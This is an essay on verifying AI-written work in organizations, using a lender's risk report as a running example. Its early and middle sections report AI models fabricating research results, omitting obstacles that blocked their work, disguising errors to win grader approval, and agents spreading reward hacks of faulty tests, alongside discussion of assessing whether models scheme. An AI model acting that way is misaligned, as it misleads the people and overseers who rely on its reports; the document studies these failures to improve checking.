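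OpenAI has also tested a model on real tasks from its own staff. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. One of OpenAI's examples was making up research results. In the invented example where 4% of AI reports are faulty, another 1 in 400 would raise the total from 40 per 1,000 to about 42 or 43. Ordinary mistakes would still account for most of the faulty reports, though a made-up result may do more harm than a slip. The 1 in 400 figure also includes only the misbehavior that OpenAI recognized.

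Newer models still sometimes do this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, which suggests that the models can report obstacles when told to.

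An honest note about an obstacle may be the only warning a manager gets if they don't check the work. If the lender's agent can't open the subsidiary's loan file and leaves that out of its report, the manager won't know to ask about the file, and the 18% property figure will look as reliable as any other.

### Which errors are left after training

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes the errors that graders notice and leaves the ones they don't. The remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, because reviewers tend to miss much the same things as graders.

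The effect of this on the number of undetected errors is easy to overstate. Suppose an untrained model makes 200 errors in a large batch of reports, half of them easy to see and half hard. Graders and reviewers each catch 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. If training corrects every type of error that the graders catch, it removes 80 easy errors and 10 hard ones. But it may instead teach the model to disguise some of the easy errors, for example by presenting a skipped step as finished. The last row of the table shows the result if the model disguises 40 of the 80.

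| | Easy to see | Hard to see | All errors | Caught by reviewers | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| Training corrects errors | 20 | 90 | 110 | 25 | 85 |
| Training disguises 40 of them | 20 | 130 | 150 | 29 | 121 |

When training corrects errors without disguising any, the detection rate falls from 45% to 23%, as Bowkis and colleagues would predict. But fewer errors go undetected than before. The number of undetected errors rises only if training disguises at least 28 of the 80 errors.

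If nobody reviews the reports, every error goes undetected, so training reduces undetected errors in both cases, from 200 to 110 or 150. The concentration of errors in blind spots therefore matters most to organizations that do some checking and rely on it. For other organizations, it matters mainly if they later want to find out what went wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones. AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents that share the same training also tend to make correlated errors, and they may eventually use arguments that no person can follow. These expectations are reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure whether reviewers miss a larger share of AI errors than of human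 errors in the same kind of research.

### AI agents that do safety research

Bowkis and colleagues made this argument about AI safety research. One plan is for AI agents to do a growing share of it. At each stage, people and agents would together estimate the chance that the next model isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is high enough, the developer would release the model, which would then help assess its successor.

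This involves at least two hard-to-check tasks. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to use indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, and judge what these imply. They also have to combine many results into one estimate, which can be wrong even if every result is sound.

Suppose researchers start with a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), and the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how AI models work, together they may provide no more evidence than one paper would. In that case the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is still 33%. Researchers who treated the papers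 as independent would then underestimate that chance by a factor of more than 300, even if every figure in the papers were correct.

The lender could make the same mistake by treating four quarterly reports as four independent confirmations of its property lending, when all four came from the same faulty query. The lender would probably survive and correct the query once it found the error, but a developer might already have released a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that the agents are scheming, so their argument depends only on ordinary mistakes and graders who can't recognize them.

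A consultant's report or meeting minutes don't have the stakes of this special case, but the reasoning about combined evidence still applies, since any organization that relies on many AI-written documents may be counting one assumption many times. Human research has this problem too. The paper's example is the luminiferous ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought light traveled through until later experiments led them to give up the idea.

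### Feedback lost at work and feedback lost in training

An office that never checks its AI reports loses feedback on how the work turned out, but this doesn't by itself change the model. When a developer's graders can't check the model's work, their scores still change the model, which affects work in every office that uses it. Either problem can occur without the other, so an office that checks its reports carefully may still be using a badly graded model.

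The two become connected when developers use customers' reactions as scores, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings. Suppose customers approve every report unless they verify it and find an error, and anyone who verifies a faulty report finds the error. If v is the share of reports that customers verify and e is the error rate, then

approval rate = 1 − v × e

If customers verify 2% of reports (v = 2%), a model that gets 10% of reports wrong has an approval rate of 99.8%, and one that gets 4% wrong has a rate of 99.92%, a gap of 0.12 percentage points. If better formatting raises approvals by one point, training on these approvals rewards the formatting about eight times as much as the improvement in accuracy. If customers verified half of all reports, the accuracy gap would be 3 points, and training would reward the improvement in accuracy more than the formatting.

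The manager could be more likely to approve the wrong report than the correct one. A correct property figure of 23% exceeds the lender's limit and makes work for the manager, who may ask the agent to look again. The manager approves the incorrect figure of 18% at once. If the vendor used those reactions as scores, it would train the model to produce reassuring figures.

How much of this happens is unclear. Greenblatt thinks companies are fairly likely to train models on customers' work, or on tasks based on it, partly to fix overselling. That could help a lot if the scores came from eventual outcomes, such as whether the software worked or the loans went bad, but it would help much less if the scores were approvals from people who hadn't looked at the work. Later models may also learn the same errors, more slowly, from documents that earlier models wrote. In Catalini and colleagues' terms,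 any of these could lower the alignment of AI work without the firms that buy it noticing.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Unchecked work can also affect AI agents without retraining, because agents read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents (agents are counted again in each round). Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by cheating instead of doing the task. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the agents had programming exercises with a faulty test. They were told not to get around the test and could report the fault instead.

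| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only legitimate work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
| A new problem, after an empty record on an earlier one | 32% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between 4% and 94% is far too large to be explained that way. In experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and nearly all copied it when it was labeled "accepted".

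When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work they could imitate. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Newsroom America reports that cheating in these networks rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, and that warnings from agents who followed the rules slowed the increase.

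Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, so putting agents in teams doesn't inevitably cause the behavior. In most of the experiments, researchers planted the first cheat, so the results measure how cheating spreads better than how often it starts. The tasks were programming exercises with a known fault, which are very different from having an agent write reports at a bank.

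Still, an office archive partly resembles the shared record in these experiments. It holds last quarter's risk report with the chief risk officer's approval, and the next agent may use that report as a model. If the earlier agent skipped a step and the officer approved the report anyway, the approval works like an "accepted" label, even though nobody verified the report. Human analysts also reuse last quarter's report, but agents may do so faster, since hundreds of them can read the same example in a day.

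### Reasons to expect improvement

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70% that within a year the specific faults he had described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to getting useful work from AI. He put the chance that they would virtually disappear at about 45%. The year isn't over, and OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 are consistent with partial progress, with fewer improper actions but more unreported obstacles in some tests.

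The forecast applies to tasks about as easy to check as the ones he was working on, but he thought it very likely that similar behavior would persist on tasks that are hard to check. Developers may therefore find it easier to train a model to include every subsidiary than to train it to judge whether the lender is taking too much risk.

Some of the behavior may come from limited ability, in which case better models will have less of it whatever the graders do. An agent that skips a step may not have understood that the step mattered. Greenblatt accepts that he often can't separate the two explanations. The models often described a problem correctly as soon as he asked about it, which is some evidence against a pure lack of ability. But asking directly also points a model to the problem, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had already noticed it.

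Developers also have commercial reasons to fix these faults. A customer who finds out that an agent reported unfinished work as finished may switch to a competitor. This pressure is weak for faults that customers never discover, and Greenblatt doubts that it will solve the versions of the problem that are harder to measure. If he is right, developers will fix overselling first in areas such as software, where customers notice when a program doesn't run, and last in reports that are archived without being read.

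The most encouraging reply is that good behavior learned on tasks people can grade may carry over to tasks they can't. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports some support for this from Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not in separate audits. If honesty about unfinished work carries over in the same way, developers won't need graders who can check every risk report.

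Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful about tasks that depend on difficult judgments. AI models write well, but people can recognize good writing, so this success doesn't show that skill carries over to work that people are bad at judging. They also note that measuring whether good behavior has carried over to a task requires some way to grade that task, which makes the problem circular.

One of their suggestions would at least partly get around this. Researchers could choose tasks that experts can grade reliably but other people can't, train a model with scores from the non-experts, and then have the experts grade the results. For office work, they could use old loan books that auditors have since checked in full. A model could write the risk report from the data available at the time, and the researchers would already know which subsidiaries the report should have included.

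## Tests of ways to restore checking

AI makes work cheaper to check as well as to produce, so it could lead organizations to check more of their work than before. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) makes this case for software. A formal proof shows that a program behaves as specified, in a form that a computer can check step by step. Such proofs used to take experts so long that few companies wrote them. Kleppmann expects AI to write them cheaply, and would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Mistakes the AI makes while writing a proof don't matter, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step.

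Cheaper checks would also make more office work worth checking. In the earlier example of the lender's unread files, verifying an AI-written file with a 0.1% chance of later use saves $10 on average. That doesn't justify a $200 check by an analyst, but it would justify a $1 check by an AI agent that finds the same share of errors.

### AI searches for errors

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) ran a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,500 papers that two leading AI conferences and a journal had already reviewed and published. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or text that contradicts a table, and a second pass removed doubtful ones. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. One paper had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold.

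The researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83%). They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors. These figures suggest that the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes (4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60), of which the checker misses 2.6. The estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The people who confirmed the flags had also built the checker. Still, it found many errors in human work that had passed review, and probably nobody would have looked for them again.

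False alarms add to the cost of checking. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best system caught 71 of 100 planted errors for about four cents each in computing, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers. If a person spends five minutes on each comment, the review takes 43 hours, or 36 minutes for every planted error caught. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak didn't assess them. For the lender's unread file, one false alarm that takes an analyst 15 minutes at $50 an hour raises the cost of a $1 check to $13.50, more than the $10 the check saves.

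AI searches for errors can create a new kind of unchecked work, a long list of possible errors. This has already happened in software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that an Anthropic model had listed 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects by May 22, 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 91%, though Anthropic (2026) counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as confirmed. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, because there weren't enough people. The projects had adopted 97 fixes. In a similar effort, the security firm Trail of Bits has reported 2,036 potential bugs, and the projects have adopted fixes for 466 of them.

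The lender's missing subsidiary resembles a logic bug in software, because the query runs normally but returns the wrong answer. Automated tools rarely detect such bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using AI to find them. The simplest worked best, which is encouraging for an office that can't build an elaborate system.

An AI checker can search reports that nobody reads, as well as those that people read without testing or judge by how polished they look. It is weakest at finding omissions. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions. To catch the missing subsidiary, the checker would also need a list of the companies the lender owns.

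### Work that a computer can prove correct

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), but nobody has to read them because a computer checks every step.

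EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one type of computer. Within those limits, the programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They may still return the wrong answer, like the lender's faulty query, which also finished without a crash.

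Proofs can also establish that an answer is right, and mathematics has made the most progress with this approach. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof in the programming language Lean in 11 days. According to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do the same for their own papers.

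On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Errors in office reports are less likely to be corrected this quickly, since few of those reports get this much expert attention in a day.

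Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement they care about. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena found about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who took the presence of Lean code as a sign of quality would be relying on a proxy.

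*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) discusses OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It points out that the Lean proof doesn't follow the argument in the written paper. A machine-checked proof can therefore be correct without confirming the written argument that comes with it.

Reading the statement can be hard work. Xena describes a machine-checked proof of a famous classification in algebra. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which nobody claims to have checked carefully. Succinct, a software company, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the main human bottleneck in formalizing a paper with Claude was getting the definitions and statements into a form people could audit. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, also find in *The proof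 is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification as proofs have become easier to produce.

For the risk report, the specification might define the property share as commercial property loans divided by all loans, across every company the lender owns. A computer could then check the query against that definition. If the specification used "all loans in the database" instead, the faulty query would pass. A manager would still have to notice the difference, but would only have to read one sentence rather than twenty pages.

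A strategy memo can't have such a specification. Suppose it recommends that the lender expand into commercial property. Whether this is right depends on future prices, competitors' reactions and how much risk the owners will accept, and experts could disagree about each of these. A computer can prove that the memo's forecast follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are reasonable or that the memo left nothing out.

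Formal proof therefore suits tasks that have exact requirements and recur often enough to justify the effort of writing a specification. For those tasks, it works whether people read the output, judge it by its polish or ignore it. It doesn't help with judgments that only later events can test.

### When one AI reviews another's judgment

A company can ask a second AI model to criticize the strategy memo. This costs very little, but its value depends on whether the second model notices what the first one missed. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of errors. The share that gets past both is

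missed by both = 20% × share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses

| How the checkers' blind spots overlap | Missed by both | Out of 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 40 |
| The second misses half of what the first missed | 10% | 100 |
| Identical | 20% | 200 |

Different AI models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so their errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

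Litvak's results allow a similar check for models that review documents. Each of the eleven systems missed between 29 and 70 of the 100 planted errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 0.015%, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100, but they missed seven. Combining different systems still raised the number caught from 71, the best single result, to 93 at low cost. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore use a different model, and should treat agreement between models as weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

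Checking work against different information probably helps more than checking it with a different model. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite parts of the main Python software in Lean, and a second agent had to accept each piece. By November it had accepted 4,071 functions. The rewritten functions also had to match the real software on tens of thousands of inputs, and Lean checked the proofs. These tests can catch errors the second agent misses. The strategy memo has no comparable test, and a persuasive argument in it may mislead an AI reviewer as easily as a manager.

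Fahn and Li argue that people check less once they believe a system has already checked, so AI review can also make people less careful. Suppose a manager catches 50% of errors alone and an AI checker catches 60%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 80%. If the manager stops checking, the total falls to 60%, which is still better than the manager alone. The result could be worse for omissions. If the manager catches 40% of them and the AI catches only 10%, the share the lender misses rises from 60% to 90% when the manager relies on the AI alone.

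That risk doesn't arise for reports that would otherwise go straight into the archive, so an AI review of them is almost entirely beneficial, as long as nobody later mistakes the review for verification. When only later events can show whether a recommendation is right, an AI review can still expose contradictions and weak reasoning.

### Redoing a random sample

None of these methods tells the lender how many errors remain. To find out, it can have people redo a random sample of finished work, including reports that an AI checker has passed. If e is the error rate and q is the chance that a check catches a faulty report, then

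chance that n checks find nothing = (1 − q × e)ⁿ

If the checker misses nothing and the error rate is 1%, the chance that 300 checks find no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the lender redoes 300 reports and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the checker catches only half of the faulty reports, the lender can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 2%.

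At $200 per check, 300 checks cost $60,000. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many outputs a company produces, so the cost is 60 cents per output for a company with 100,000 outputs a year, but $60 per output for one with 1,000. A small company could accept less certainty. Thirty checks cost $6,000, and if they turn up no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 10%, or about 20% if the checker catches only half of the errors.

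Sampling can also show whether AI does unchecked work better than the people it replaced. Suppose the true error rates are 10% for people and 4% for AI, and the lender redoes 300 old reports by each. A perfect checker would find about 30 faulty human reports and 12 faulty AI ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A checker who catches half of the faulty reports would find about 15 and 6, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 20. The lender should hide from the checker who wrote each report, since people say they examine AI work more closely.

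The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. If 300 reports use the same query, redoing them tests the query only once. The lender would do better to sample queries than documents. It should also sample more heavily where a mistake would be expensive, because an error rate of 1% still means 1,000 faulty outputs in 100,000.

Random sampling works for reports that nobody reads, because it selects reports whether or not anyone has opened them. It works equally well for reports that people read without checking or judge by their polish. For a forecast or a judgment about risk, a checker can redo the calculations but can't establish whether the conclusion is right. Sampling mainly provides an estimate of how common errors are and corrects few of them directly, although the chance of a check can make human writers more careful.

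### Errors planted on purpose

The lender needs to know q to interpret a sample, and it can estimate q by planting errors. If it plants one error in each of 50 reports and the checker finds 30, q is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points.

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats for more than two decades. Software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener that it wasn't real. This measures performance and makes threats seem less rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured the effect of rarity in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

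The practice hasn't guaranteed good results at airports. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got fake weapons or explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators carried some of the items on their bodies, and adding images to bag X-rays doesn't test whether screeners catch those. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the agency in charge had incomplete data from its planted images. Seeding errors tests only the step where they are planted, and an organization has to collect the results to learn from them.

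The police technology company Axon offers a similar feature in Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio. Departments can have it insert obvious errors that an officer must remove before submitting the report. Axon doesn't appear to have published figures on how often officers miss these errors or whether the feature helps officers find real ones. Departments can use an absurd sentence to catch officers who didn't read the draft, but not to tell whether those who did read it compared it with the recording.

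Results from other AI work show why these tests are worth running. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, a weakness that the high approval rate in ordinary logs couldn't have revealed. But the difficulty of the errors matters a great deal. The models caught Litvak's first set so easily that it was useless for comparing them, so Litvak had to delete information from the papers to make the test harder. The lender should likewise remove one company's loans from a test report instead of only changing a figure.

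Seeding takes staff time to write realistic errors and to remove them afterward. A planted error that affects a real decision is worse than no test, so it is safer to plant errors in copies of reports, provided checkers can't tell the copies from the originals. The method helps with work that people read without testing or judge by its appearance. If nobody opens a report, every planted error will go undetected, which confirms that the detection rate is zero but doesn't raise it.

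### Scoring forecasts and recommendations against events

For work that only later events can test, the lender can at least prepare for the test. Instead of writing that property prices "may weaken", the report could give a 10% chance that they fall by more than a fifth within two years. Once the two years are over, anyone can score the forecast with

score = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if prices hold and 0.81 if they fall, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

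Organizations can score the forecasts in their ordinary reports against what happened. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at telling what would happen from what wouldn't. Their main fault, which their managers couldn't have known without the scores, was that they tended to be less confident than their record justified. Adjusting their probabilities made the forecasts more accurate.

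A single outcome is weak evidence of how accurate an AI agent's forecasts are. If the agent gives each of 40 unrelated events a 10% chance, about four should happen. If ten do, it has probably underestimated the risks. But 40 loans in the same city aren't 40 separate tests, because one fall in prices affects all of them.

Recording forecasts takes little effort. The delay is a bigger problem, because a score that arrives in 2028 may be for a model that the lender replaced in 2026. Asking the agent to forecast past events avoids the wait, but the test is unfair if the agent learned the outcomes in training. Shorter-term forecasts, such as forecasts of next quarter's missed payments, are a reasonable compromise.

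Recommendations are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If the committee follows advice to stop property lending, it never learns how the loans would have performed. It can still score the predictions behind the advice. For decisions that recur often and carry little risk, it could follow the AI's advice in a randomly chosen half of cases and compare the results. Scoring can be used on work that proofs and samples can't check, and it works even if nobody read the original report, provided the forecast was clear.

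### Liability, insurance and required reviews

Laws and contracts can require a person to review AI work or make someone pay when it causes harm. The evidence on whether this leads to real checks is mixed. Company audits are a useful comparison. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found higher fees and signs of better audits after Britain began to require the lead auditor's personal signature. The United States later required audit firms to disclose the lead auditor's name, but did not require a personal signature. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found no clear improvement in audit quality after that change.

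Personal responsibility may therefore change behavior, but auditors also face inspections and lawsuits that could expose poor work, while most people who approve internal reports do not. Even lawyers, who sign their filings and can be penalized for false ones, are submitting fake citations in growing numbers.

Rules that only require human review look weaker. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do much of what the policies expect of them. The rules can then make a faulty system look safe. A rule that required reviewers to keep evidence of a test, such as a rerun query, would be harder to satisfy with just a signature, but it would add the full work of verification to every report it covers.

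Insurance could lead a lender to check either less or more. A policy that pays for AI errors reduces the lender's own loss and therefore its reason to check. An insurer that bases the premium on the results of a random sample would give the lender a reason to check more. Little evidence so far shows which effect is larger.

Required reviews apply mainly to reports that someone already handles, and they may replace reading with real tests or only add another signature. Liability can also apply to judgments that later events show to be wrong, but only if someone suffers a loss and can connect it to the report, which rarely happens when nobody has read it.
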